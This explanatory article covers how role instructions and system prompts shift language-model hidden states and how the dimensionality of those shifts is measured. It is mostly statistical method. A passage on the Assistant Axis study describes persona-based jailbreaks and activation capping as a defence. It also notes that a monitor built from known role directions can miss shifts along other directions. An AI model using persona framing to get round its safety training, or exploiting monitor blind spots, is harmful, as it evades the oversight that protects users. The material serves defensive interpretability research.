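# How many directions system prompts and role instructions move a language model's hidden states along

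## What a prompt-induced shift is and what its dimensionality means

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model, usually to set the model's task, its manner or the character it should play. A role instruction assigns a character, as in "You are a programmer" or "Act as a pirate". Such text changes what the model writes by changing its internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. Researchers can record these numbers in any model whose weights are public, so they can measure how much the changes produced by different roles have in common. Several hundred roles might all push the internal state along the same few directions, or each might push it in a direction of its own. The dimensionality of these prompt-induced shifts is the number of independent directions needed to describe them.

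### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) briefly describes how they work. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on the token's own vector. Both add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

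This running vector is called the residual stream. According to a course page from Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, the idea comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats the residual stream as a single high-dimensional state that evolves from layer to layer. Here, "hidden state" and "activation" both mean this vector.

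The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, and that number is the model's width. Much of the evidence on roles comes from three models with public weights. Google's Gemma 2 27B has a width of 4,608 and 46 layers, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has a width of 5,120, according to its configuration, and 64 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, the dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for the 70-billion-parameter size. A hidden state in Gemma 2 27B is one point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much each of the 4,608 entries changes relative to the others, and it need not line up with any single entry.

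A system prompt affects later tokens through attention. At every layer, each token produces a key vector, which works as an index entry, and a value vector, which holds content. The model matches a later token's query vector against the earlier keys and adds the best-matching values to that token's residual stream. The words "Act as a pirate" can therefore alter the state at every token of the answer. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links into a token that has 100 others before it in Llama 3 70B (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. So the architecture does not confine a system prompt to a handful of directions. If the shifts use only a few, the reason must lie in what the model learned or in which prompts the researchers compared.

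### The default Assistant and the shift away from it

The starting point for a shift is usually the default Assistant, the persona a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it a role. Anthropic describes this persona as the result of two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text of every kind, and so to imitate every kind of character that appears in text. In post-training, its developers pick one of those characters, a helpful assistant, and train the model to answer as that character.

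*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the role studies on the three models above, with 275 roles from *editor* and *gamer* to *oracle* and *hive*. To record the default, the researchers asked their questions once with no system prompt and again under each of four neutral ones, such as "Respond as yourself", then averaged over the five conditions. Averaging seems sensible, because even a neutral system prompt adds tokens that the bare question lacks.

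Now fix a layer. Write h(p, q) for the hidden state when the model has system prompt p and question q, and h(0, q) for the hidden state on the same question under the default prompt. The prompt-induced shift is the difference:

s(p, q) = h(p, q) − h(0, q)

A hidden state is a vector whose number of entries equals the model's width. Researchers differ on which tokens to take it from. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's personas, uses the state at the final token of the prompt. Lu and colleagues average the state over all the tokens of the response.

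A shift measured on one question mixes two things. Take a question that Lu and colleagues used: "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A model playing a pirate will move away from its default state partly because it is playing a pirate and partly because this question happens to invite talk of theft. On a question about bread the second part would differ. Averaging over m questions keeps what is common to them:

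s(p) = [s(p, q1) + s(p, q2) + … + s(p, qm)] / m

Lu and colleagues used 240 questions and five wordings of each role instruction, which gives 1,200 responses per role before any filtering. A count of directions among the averaged shifts leaves out the part of the shift that depends on the question, even though that part affects the model's output whenever someone asks that question.

Many studies, including Lu and colleagues', use role vectors that are plain averages of activations, with no default subtracted. This makes almost no difference to the number of directions found, because subtracting the same default vector from every role vector shifts the whole set without changing its shape, and the analysis depends only on the shape. The two methods give exactly the same result when every role is averaged over the same questions. They differ slightly for Lu and colleagues, who discarded responses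 in which a judge model found too little of the role, leaving different roles with different questions.

### From a table of shifts to a spectrum

The averaged shifts form a matrix with one row per role and one column per entry of the residual stream. Lu and colleagues had more rows than roles because they kept separate vectors for responses that played a role fully and responses that played it while still identifying as an AI. They dropped any vector based on fewer than ten responses.

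| Model | Rows (role vectors) | Columns (width) | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4,608 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 5,120 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 8,192 | 80 |

The method for describing the shape of a cloud of 463 points in 5,120 dimensions works the same way in two dimensions, where the points can be plotted. Suppose a model had a width of 2 and four roles gave these shifts: pirate (13, 3), ghost (7, −3), banker (11, −1) and nurse (9, 1). Their mean is (10, 0), the shift all four roles share. Subtracting it, a step called centring, leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

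The variance of these remainders, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, is 5 in each column. When the remainders are plotted on graph paper, the pirate and the ghost sit far apart on the rising diagonal, while the banker and the nurse sit close to the centre on the falling one. The variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one, so nine tenths of the total variance of 10 lies in one direction.

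Principal component analysis finds those diagonals in any number of dimensions. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points vary most. The second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until no variance remains. If X holds the centred shifts of n roles, the components are the eigenvectors of XᵀX / n and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, which is 9, 1 in the toy example.

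In three dimensions, the spectrum has three values. One large value and two small ones describe a cigar-shaped cloud, two large values and a small one describe a pancake, and three equal values describe a ball. Real spectra are longer, but the number of points limits their length. After the mean is subtracted, n points can vary along at most n − 1 directions, so Qwen's 463 role vectors can vary along at most 462, even though the model's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions.

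### Between a single line and no summary at all

Suppose that every role moved the state along one line. The pirate's shift might be 4 times a direction u, the ghost's 7 times u, and the banker's half of u. The spectrum would have one non-zero entry. Once a researcher had measured u, a single number would describe each role, and the Qwen table would shrink from 2,370,560 entries to 5,583, with 5,120 for u and one multiplier for each of the 463 rows.

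At the other extreme, every role's shift would be equally long and at right angles to all the others. The hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, which is more than enough for this. The spectrum would then be flat, with 462 equal entries. Ten directions would capture about 2% of the variance, and measuring the pirate's shift would not help predict the ghost's.

The shifts that Lu and colleagues measured fall between these cases but much closer to the first, since 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variance among role vectors. That figure covers only differences between roles, whereas hidden states also vary with topic, grammar and everything else in a text. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, persona space (the space spanned by the leading role components) accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the activation variance. Roles may therefore differ along only a few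 directions even though most of the variance in the residual stream lies outside them.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

A researcher who has a spectrum may want to know how many directions carry the variance, whether the first direction dominates, or what that direction represents. The answers are largely independent.

Having a main axis is different from being low-dimensional. Suppose the first component of a spectrum has 50% of the variance and fifty others have 1% each. The first component is a main axis by any ordinary standard, since it is fifty times as large as any other, yet it takes 21 components to reach 70% of the variance. If a spectrum instead has four components with 25% each, three are enough to pass 70%. This second spectrum fits the term "low-dimensional" better than the first, but it has no main axis because its components are equal.

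The calculation does not use the roles' names, so a person has to interpret each direction by looking at which roles lie at either end and judging what separates them. Lu and colleagues found characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end of the first component and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other, and they interpreted this component as similarity to the default Assistant. That reading is plausible, but a list of names cannot establish it. Ghosts and consultants presumably also differ in how formally and at what length they write, and a component that tracked formality might sort the roles in much the same order. Lu and colleagues define their Assistant Axis by a direct comparison with the default Assistant because the first component of another model might represent something else.

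*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* counts how many directions carry the variation across 1,000 prompted personas, separately from what those directions mean. It cites earlier work on an Assistant direction, but its own count would stay the same even if fine-tuning moved all the personas together, far from the default Assistant.

### What rides on the count

Whether a few directions can stand in for the effect of any prompt matters in practice because a model's position along a known direction takes little compute to measure or change. Measuring it takes one dot product per token, which is practical throughout a conversation. To change it, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the position along their Assistant Axis and, whenever the state fell below the floor, moved it back up to the floor at several layers at once. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to persona-based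 jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a persona to get round its safety training) by nearly 60%, with no loss on their capability tests.

One direction explained a lot there, but it doesn't capture everything a role does to a model's behaviour. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked it something harmful, its position along the axis correlated only moderately with its rate of harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52). The roles *angel* and *demon* lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The difference between the two must lie along other directions, which could account for little of the variance among roles and still determine whether the model answers a dangerous question.

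A claim about any prompt is harder to support, because a spectrum describes only the prompts used to compute it. Lu and colleagues suspect that their 275 roles miss some dimensions of persona. A prompt unlike all of those roles could move the hidden state along a direction that none of them did, and a monitor built from the roles' components would not detect that part of the shift.

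## Choosing the prompts, questions and tokens

Before computing a spectrum, a researcher has to pick the roles, word each one, choose questions for the model to answer and decide which tokens to read. They may also discard responses that don't express the role and subtract a default. Each of these choices can change the spectrum, so two teams that choose differently could count different numbers of directions in the same model.

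These choices vary widely across four studies. Lu and colleagues mapped as many kinds of character as they could in three large chat models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, looked for curvature in the space of personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested whether a role vector reliably measures a role, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

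| | Lu and colleagues | *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* | Xu and colleagues | Sampedro Mazon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 275, human and non-human | 1,000 persona descriptions | About 2,000 persona descriptions | 6 occupations |
| Wordings per role | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Questions | 240 | None | 40 | 90 |
| Tokens | Average over the response | Final token of the prompt | Last token of the response | Average over the response |
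| Layer | Middle | All 94 | One per model, from 12 to 16 | 19 to 21 (Qwen), 12 (Llama) |
| Filter | Model judge, at least 10 responses per vector | None | None | Model judge, with weights by score |
| Default to subtract | None | None | Neutral prompt, same question | Default prompt, same question |
| Role responses per model | 330,000 | 0 | About 80,000 | 16,200 at each temperature |

The last row is the product of the rows above it, except that Sampedro Mazon's team also repeated the whole procedure 30 times at each sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words).

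### Which roles, in how many wordings

Principal component analysis gives every row of the matrix the same weight, so the mix of roles matters as well as their number. In the toy example, the variance was 9 along the pirate–ghost diagonal and 1 along the banker–nurse diagonal. Adding nine near-copies of the banker and nine of the nurse, as a list heavy in office and hospital jobs might, changes these variances to about 1.6 and 1.8. The banker–nurse diagonal then becomes the first component, even though the original roles have the same positions as before.

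Real lists differ in this way. Lu and colleagues made their list with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes leviathans and hives as well as reviewers and consultants. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* takes its personas from PersonaHub, a large synthetic collection with entries such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Xu and colleagues took 1,500 personas from the same collection and added 500 literary characters to get rare combinations of traits that synthetic personas seldom have. A list with no ghosts or leviathans will probably show less variance between fantastical characters and office workers, even if the model has a strong direction for that difference.

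Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used six occupations, which leave at most five directions after centring, so their design can't show how many directions roles use in general. They designed it as a harder test of each vector, using occupations that partly overlap. A mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law know much the same things but approach them differently, while the law professor and a general professor share an academic stance but not a field. If the vectors for these pairs had coincided, there would be little reason to trust the finer differences in a larger collection.

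Averaging over more wordings of a role instruction makes the resulting vector depend more on the role and less on any one sentence. Lu's team intended each of its five instructions to bring out a different side of the role. For a programmer, the examples in the team's template stress encyclopedic knowledge, a love of debugging and a talent for explaining libraries. Averaging over the five keeps what they have in common. If the wording-specific parts were independent and equally large, their variance in the average would be a fifth of what it is for a single wording.

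A single wording offers no such protection. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, every description begins with "You are roleplaying as the following persona". Centring removes what those words contribute, because it is much the same in every vector, but it does not remove details specific to one description, such as the Himalayan flora. The same study's questionnaire experiments put the persona in the user's message, with no system prompt. A model may well treat the two positions differently, so a count from personas in user messages need not hold for system prompts.

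### Which questions

The three studies that used questions asked every role the same ones. If the lawyer answered legal questions and the cashier answered questions about tills, their vectors would differ by subject even if the model ignored the roles.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues took this furthest by having the models answer, in each occupation's role, 15 questions from its own field and 75 from the others' fields. They weighted the two groups equally in the final vector so that the 75 would not dominate the 15. They also built a separate vector for each role from each group and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At temperature 1, a role's two vectors stayed similar despite the change of subject, with an average of 0.79 in Qwen and 0.77 in Llama, compared with 0.37 and 0.55 for vectors of different roles.

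Changing the questions still turned a role's vector by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.77), close to the 37 degrees between the lawyer and the law professor in Llama. Some of that turn is noise, because the comparison between question groups used single runs, whereas the comparison between roles used averages over 30. Even so, a role vector depends partly on which questions the researchers asked.

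The content of the questions also matters. Lu's team wanted questions that different characters would answer differently. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rewrite items from three personality questionnaires as situations. In one, you find an envelope with $500 in an empty hotel hallway and must say what you would do. This question should separate an honest persona from a dishonest one, but probably not a botanist from a geologist. When researchers read response tokens, the spectrum covers how roles differ while answering the chosen questions. Many of those differences would probably shrink on a set of arithmetic problems.

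### Which tokens

The hidden state at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. If a model responds as a pirate, the average of its hidden states over the response therefore reflects the pirate's vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, as well as anything the model represents about being a pirate.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found one such habit. Llama often named its role, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", and at temperature 0 it did so in 27.5% of the responses used to build the vectors. Qwen did so in at most 0.1%. When the researchers rebuilt Llama's vectors without those responses, the lawyer's new vector had a cosine of 0.945 with the old one. After they removed the direction shared by all six roles, the cosine was only 0.85, which is more relevant because centring also removes that direction. Dropping the responses also changed the mix of questions, which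 may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that a model's verbal habit can show up in its role vectors.

The same team also limited differences in length and format by ending every role prompt, as well as the default prompt, with a request for a concise answer in four to six bullets or short paragraphs. This makes a professor's vector less likely to differ from a cashier's merely because the model writes longer answers as a professor.

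Lu and colleagues fed the responses that the chat version of Gemma had written in its roles to the base version, which had only gone through pre-training. The two models' first principal components had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Lu's team took the overall match as a sign that the persona directions probably exist before post-training. But both models read the same text, so their components should also match closely if much of the variance reflected how the text was written, and both explanations may be partly right.

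If style does contribute, it probably lowers the number of directions counted. Bards, prophets and ghosts may all answer in the same theatrical style, and their hidden states, averaged over response tokens, would then shift in the same direction even if the model represents the characters quite differently.

Reading the final prompt token avoids this because the model hasn't written anything yet. It also takes only one pass through the model per persona and involves no random sampling, but the hidden state at that point carries the topic of the description. If the prompt stops at the end of the description, the final token is a piece of the word "flora". If the chat format adds markers afterwards, the final token is the same for every persona, but its hidden state still carries information about the mountains and plants through attention. With 1,000 descriptions, the many topics would tend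 to spread the variance over many small directions and raise the count. This too is an inference. If one model's count comes from prompt tokens and another's from response tokens, the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

For *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, the final prompt token was still a sensible choice because all three versions of Qwen3 received the same words. Using responses would have meant comparing different texts, which were often incoherent. On open-ended questions, Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code and 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

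Xu and colleagues used the last response token, which is an intermediate case. Most responses end in a full stop or an end marker, so the token at that position varies little between personas. Its hidden state can still reflect the style of the response, because attention gives it access to the earlier tokens. Using a single token also means less averaging within each response than in studies that used the whole response.

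A researcher could separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the text by giving the model one fixed response and changing only the system prompt before it. The response tokens would then be the same for every role, so any difference between their vectors would come from the prompt. This setup is somewhat artificial, because the model would be processing words that it would never have generated in some roles, such as a pirate.

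### Whether to filter, and what to subtract

Models don't always play the role they are given, so Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini score every response from 0 to 3. A response scored 0 if the model refused, 1 if it said it couldn't be the role but offered to help, 2 if it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role, and 3 if it played the role fully. The researchers kept only responses that scored 2 or 3.

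Suppose a model plays the pirate in every response but the tax adviser in only half, and answers as the default Assistant the rest of the time. Without a filter to remove the responses that are out of role, the tax adviser's average shift is half as long as it should be. Across many roles, such differences add variance along the direction from the default to role-play in general, and centring doesn't remove it. Part of the spectrum would then reflect how often the model complied. Xu and colleagues averaged over all 40 responses for each persona, so their vectors may have this problem.

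Filtering has drawbacks. Roles that the model plays weakly drop out of the matrix, and others stay in with few responses. Lu's analysis gives a vector from ten responses, the minimum, the same weight as one from a thousand, though it is far noisier. A strict filter can also leave nothing to analyse. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues at first accepted only responses with the top score of 3, and at temperature 1.5 no role reached ten acceptable responses from Llama in any of 30 runs. They later accepted responses that scored 2 as well, and weighted each response by its score. This suits questions outside a role's field, where even a good performance may be subtle.

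The judge can be wrong too. Sampedro Mazon's team also used gpt-4.1-mini, and one of the researchers did a blind check on pairs of answers, one scored 3 and the other 2. The researcher preferred one answer in 49 of the pairs and agreed with the judge on 38 of them. The team's rubric differed from Lu's, but the result suggests that the line between a 2 and a 3 shouldn't be treated as sharp.

Filtering also makes the choice of default matter more. Xu's team had every persona answer the same 40 questions, so subtracting a neutral baseline made no difference to the centred spectrum. The subtraction does affect the spectrum when a filter removes different questions for different roles. Sampedro Mazon's team subtracted the default state on each question before averaging, which cancels much of the question's own contribution. Lu's team filtered without this step, so some of the variance among their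 role vectors may come from which questions were left for each role.

The default prompt should match the role prompt in everything but the role, which can be hard to arrange. Qwen2.5 has a built-in line of system text that gives its identity. The default condition kept this line and the role prompts replaced it, so the vectors may partly encode its absence, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out. But the line was missing for all six roles, so most of the effect of removing it should lie along the shared direction that centring removes.

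Lu and colleagues computed each of their 240 trait vectors by subtracting the average activation under prompts that discouraged the trait from the average under prompts that encouraged it. For *impolite*, the baseline is therefore a model prompted to be polite, not the default model. Because each trait has its own baseline, the subtraction can change the shape of the whole set of vectors, so trait spectra and role spectra aren't directly comparable, even when they come from the same model and layer.

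### Two vectors for one role

Lu's team kept the responses that scored 2 separate from those that scored 3, so a single role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot" for the role *robot*. The Qwen matrix has 463 rows from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles appear in it twice. At least 173 roles appear twice in Gemma's matrix, and at least 102 in Llama's.

The two vectors for a role differ mainly in whether the model still calls itself an AI. This difference resembles the one between the default Assistant and a character, and it appears in the matrix over a hundred times. The repetition probably adds variance along an Assistant-like direction, though this is an inference from the design rather than a measured result.

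Splitting each role into two versions can make one direction look dominant while barely changing the number of components needed to reach 70% of the variance. Suppose that roles vary equally along ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The first component then has 10% of the variance, and reaching 70% takes seven components. If every role is then split into two versions, two units either side of the original along one of the ten directions, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5. The first component now has 36% of the variance, and reaching 70% takes six components. If Lu's design has a similar effect, it matters more for the claim that an Assistant-like axis comes first than for the claim that persona space has few dimensions.

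Lu's team found that models usually took on roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, while still identifying as an AI. In the real matrix, the "somewhat" vectors may therefore cluster at the Assistant end, and some roles there may have no "fully" vector.

The trait analysis also suggests that the doubling doesn't fully explain the first component. It has only one vector per trait, yet its first component still separated qualities expected of an assistant, such as *conscientious* and *calm*, from *flippant* and *bitter*. To settle the question for roles without collecting new responses, one could drop the "somewhat" rows, rerun the principal component analysis and see how much of the first component's share remains.

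## Turning the spectrum into a number of dimensions

In the earlier example with ten equal directions, splitting every role into two versions lowered the 70% count only from seven to six. Two other common summaries of the same spectrum fell much further, the participation ratio from 10 to 5.8 and the stable rank from 10 to 2.8. All three results are correct, but the formulas weight large and small eigenvalues differently, so a "number of dimensions" means little unless the formula is given.

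### Four summaries of one spectrum

Let λ1, λ2, λ3 and so on be the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along component i:

pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ1 + λ2 + …)

The variance-threshold count for a threshold τ is the smallest k that satisfies

p1 + p2 + … + pk ≥ τ

Lu and colleagues set τ at 70%, while Xu and colleagues kept enough components to reach 99%. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) writes that such cut-offs are often arbitrary.

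The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …) = 1 / (p1² + p2² + …)

If we divide the variance into many small, equal parcels and pick two at random, p1² + p2² + … is the probability that both come from the same component. If that probability is one in four, the participation ratio is 4.

The effective rank uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread:

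effective rank = exp(−p1 ln p1 − p2 ln p2 − …)

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced this measure for signal processing, where engineers wanted a version of a matrix's rank that could take fractional values. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

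stable rank = (λ1 + λ2 + …) / λ1 = 1 / p1

If k directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, the participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank all equal k. The variance-threshold count can be lower, since seven of ten equal directions are enough to reach a 70% threshold.

For example, a spectrum might have 34 eigenvalues: one of 50, one of 10, two of 5 and thirty of 1. They add up to 100, so each eigenvalue equals its percentage of the total variance.

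The stable rank is 100/50, or 2. The squared eigenvalues add up to 2,500 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 30 = 2,680, so the participation ratio is 10,000/2,680, or about 3.7. The first four components account for exactly 70% of the variance, so the 70% count is 4. Reaching 90% takes twenty of the small components too, so the 90% count is 24. The largest eigenvalue contributes 0.35 to the entropy, the next 0.23, the two fives 0.30 together and the thirty ones 1.38. The total is about 2.26, so the entropy-based dimension is exp(2.26), or about 9.6.

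So the same 34 numbers give anything from 2 to 24 dimensions. Changing only the thirty small eigenvalues shows where the differences come from:

| Measure | Original spectrum | Thirty small eigenvalues removed | Thirty of 1 replaced by 300 of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 70% count | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 9.6 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
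| 90% count | 24 | 3 | 204 |

### What moves each number

The stable rank depends only on the first component's share of the variance. It would still be 2 whether the other half of the variance lay along one direction or a thousand. The stable rank is therefore a good measure of how much one direction dominates, but it is a poor way to count the other directions.

Squaring makes the participation ratio depend mostly on the large eigenvalues. The small ones still contribute to the total variance, so removing all thirty halves the ratio, but spreading their variance over 300 directions instead of 30 barely changes it. The same spreading changes the effective rank a lot, and the 90% count even more.

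A threshold count also depends on the threshold chosen. In the original spectrum, the four large components together account for 70%. Above that, each percentage point adds another component, so the count is five at 71% and 14 at 80%. Below 70%, the count changes slowly, with two components at 60%. A threshold of 70% would look like a natural choice here, but a slightly different set of roles could move the point where the spectrum flattens.

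Averaging over a limited number of responses leaves some random error in every role vector, and this error tends to spread over many small directions. It most affects counts based on high thresholds and the effective rank. Del Giudice notes that, in general, these measures describe all of the data, including noise, and that more noise raises the dimensionality they give. A separate test, such as a threshold from random-matrix theory, is needed to decide which small eigenvalues are noise.

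No single measure recovers the shape of the spectrum. In an earlier example, one spectrum had one component at 50% and fifty at 1% each, and another had four at 25% each. Their participation ratios are almost the same, 3.9 and 4.0, but their 70% counts are 21 and 3.

For any spectrum, the effective rank is at least as large as the participation ratio, which is at least as large as the stable rank. All three come from one formula, (p1^α + p2^α + …)^(1/(1−α)), in which a larger α gives more weight to the large shares. The participation ratio has α = 2, the effective rank is the limit as α approaches 1, and the stable rank is the limit as α grows without bound. At α = 0, the formula counts the non-zero eigenvalues, of which the example has 34. Two papers could therefore report an effective rank of 9.6 and a participation ratio of 3.7 for identical data.

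### Singular values and clashing names

Many programs don't compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They decompose the data matrix itself, with its one row per role, and return singular values. For centred data, each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value divided by the number of rows. (Some programs divide by one less than the number of rows, which changes none of the counts because every formula above uses ratios.)

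Forgetting to square the singular values greatly raises the estimated number of dimensions, because their spectrum is flatter than that of the eigenvalues. In the example, the singular values are proportional to 7.07, 3.16, 2.24, 2.24 and thirty 1s. Using them in the formulas in place of the eigenvalues raises the participation ratio from 3.7 to 20.0, the effective rank from 9.6 to 27.9 and the 70% count from 4 to 21.

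Roy and Vetterli's own definition uses singular values without squaring them. This makes no difference for a covariance matrix, because its singular values are its eigenvalues, but it changes the result for a matrix of role vectors. The definition can correctly be applied to either matrix, and it gives 27.9 for the role vectors and 9.6 for their covariance matrix.

The names of these measures are also unreliable. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) studies eight personas that correspond to stages of reasoning, such as a planner and a verifier. It reports an "effective rank" for the eight persona vectors, but its formula is the participation ratio of the squared singular values. Although that formula is sensible, it differs from the one Roy and Vetterli called effective rank.

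### Centring

Subtracting one common baseline from every role leaves the centred spectrum unchanged, as explained earlier. It does change the uncentred spectrum, which measures how far the points lie from zero, because it shifts every point by the same amount.

The four toy shifts from the first section, pirate (13, 3), ghost (7, −3), banker (11, −1) and nurse (9, 1), show this. Their eigenvalues are 9 and 1 with centring, and about 105.2 and 4.8 without it. Leaving out the centring also turns the leading direction from the diagonal that separates the pirate from the ghost to an almost horizontal line, the direction that all four shifts share. If the default state were (−10, 0), the raw activations would be the shifts plus that vector and would average to zero, so their uncentred eigenvalues would again be 9 and 1.

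Cangelosi and Goriely (2007), in *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, found the same effect in data on yeast genes. When they decomposed the raw data without centring it, one component dominated. They note that, in general, the further the mean is from zero, the larger the first singular value is relative to the others.

A shared direction can make the participation ratio low even when the shifts also differ in many other directions. Suppose six role shifts have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair. One way to build them is to give half of each shift's squared length to a direction common to all six and the other half to a direction of its own. Without centring (and without dividing by six, which affects no count), the eigenvalues are 3.5 and five of 0.5. The largest belongs to the average direction, and it equals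 the sum of any one shift's dot products with all six, which is 1 with itself plus 0.5 with each of the other five. The remaining 2.5 of the total of 6 is spread evenly over five directions. The participation ratio is 36/13.5, or about 2.7.

Centring removes the largest eigenvalue and leaves the five eigenvalues of 0.5, so the participation ratio becomes 5, the highest value possible for six centred points. The same six roles therefore look fairly concentrated before centring and as varied as possible after it.

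Herrmann and colleagues' formula has no centring step, so their results, between 1.85 and 3.74 for eight vectors, are open to the same doubt. Eight unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would have an uncentred participation ratio of 2.9, even though centring them would leave seven directions with equal variance. They also note that every vector came from the same prompt template, which could by itself lower the ratio. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the personas differ along only a few directions.

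The centred spectrum is the right one for comparing roles. Reproducing the shifts themselves, rather than the differences between them, also requires the shared direction, which adds at most one to the number of directions.

### When the baseline isn't common

The rule that subtracting a baseline makes no difference can fail when a filter removes some answers. Suppose a model's default state is (0, 0) on a question about bread and (8, 0) on a question about theft, and two roles each shift it by (0, 2) on both questions. A judge accepts both of the first role's answers, so that role's average activation is (4, 2). The judge rejects the second role's answer about theft, so that role's average is (0, 2).

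The roles have identical shifts, but their activations now lie 4 units apart. Neither centring nor subtracting the average default, (4, 0), from both removes that gap. The researcher has to subtract the default state for each remaining question, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did, which gives (0, 2) for both roles. This removes only the question's effect on the default state. If playing a pirate changes the state more on questions about theft than on questions about bread, the pirate's average will still depend on which answers the judge accepted.

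### Which way a trait vector points

Centring causes a different problem for trait vectors, which compare two opposite prompts. Calling a trait *polite* instead of *impolite* reverses its vector, even though the prompts and responses stay the same.

Reversing a vector changes the centred spectrum, because it moves the mean, but not the uncentred spectrum, because there each vector is multiplied by itself and the sign cancels. Reversing three of the six vectors above gives one centred eigenvalue of 3.5 and four of 0.5, which lowers the centred participation ratio from 5 to 2.3. The uncentred ratio stays at 2.7.

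So the choice of names for a list of traits can more than halve the centred count. This doesn't happen with roles, because a role has no opposite and its shift is always measured from the default. For trait vectors, there is a reasonable case for also reporting the uncentred spectrum, even though it is sensitive to a shared template.

### Scaling vectors and columns

Some researchers scale every vector to length 1, so that a role the model plays strongly doesn't count for more than one it plays weakly. This is a reasonable aim, but the result depends heavily on whether the scaling comes before or after centring. The four toy shifts give:

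| Treatment | First component's share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No centring, no scaling | 96% | 1.09 |
| Centring only | 90% | 1.22 |
| Scaling to length 1, then centring | 99% | 1.02 |
| Centring, then scaling to length 1 | 50% | 2.00 |

Scaling the original shifts puts them on a circle around the default state. All four point in roughly the same direction, so they lie on a short arc, which is nearly a straight line. Scaling after centring instead puts them on a circle around the average role, at the four corners of a square. The banker and the nurse, which were close to the average, now count as much as the pirate and the ghost. If their small distances from the average were mostly noise, the scaling would have magnified that noise.

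Scaling before centring also makes the choice of baseline matter again, because a vector's length depends on where zero is. With a default state of (−10, 0), this procedure gives a participation ratio of 2.00 for the raw activations and 1.02 for the shifts.

Del Giudice distinguishes measures based on the covariance matrix, which keeps each variable's own variance, from those based on the correlation matrix, which gives every variable a variance of 1. In a language model, the variables are the entries of the residual stream. If a few entries vary much more than the rest, they will dominate the covariance spectrum, and using correlations prevents this. But covariance is usually the better choice for counting directions, because its spectrum stays the same when the axes are rotated, while the correlation spectrum generally changes.

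### Curved surfaces and intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far count straight directions. A set of points can span many of them even when a single number is enough to locate each point.

Consider a closed curve with k harmonics, where an angle θ runs once round the circle and determines 2k coordinates:

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos kθ, sin kθ)

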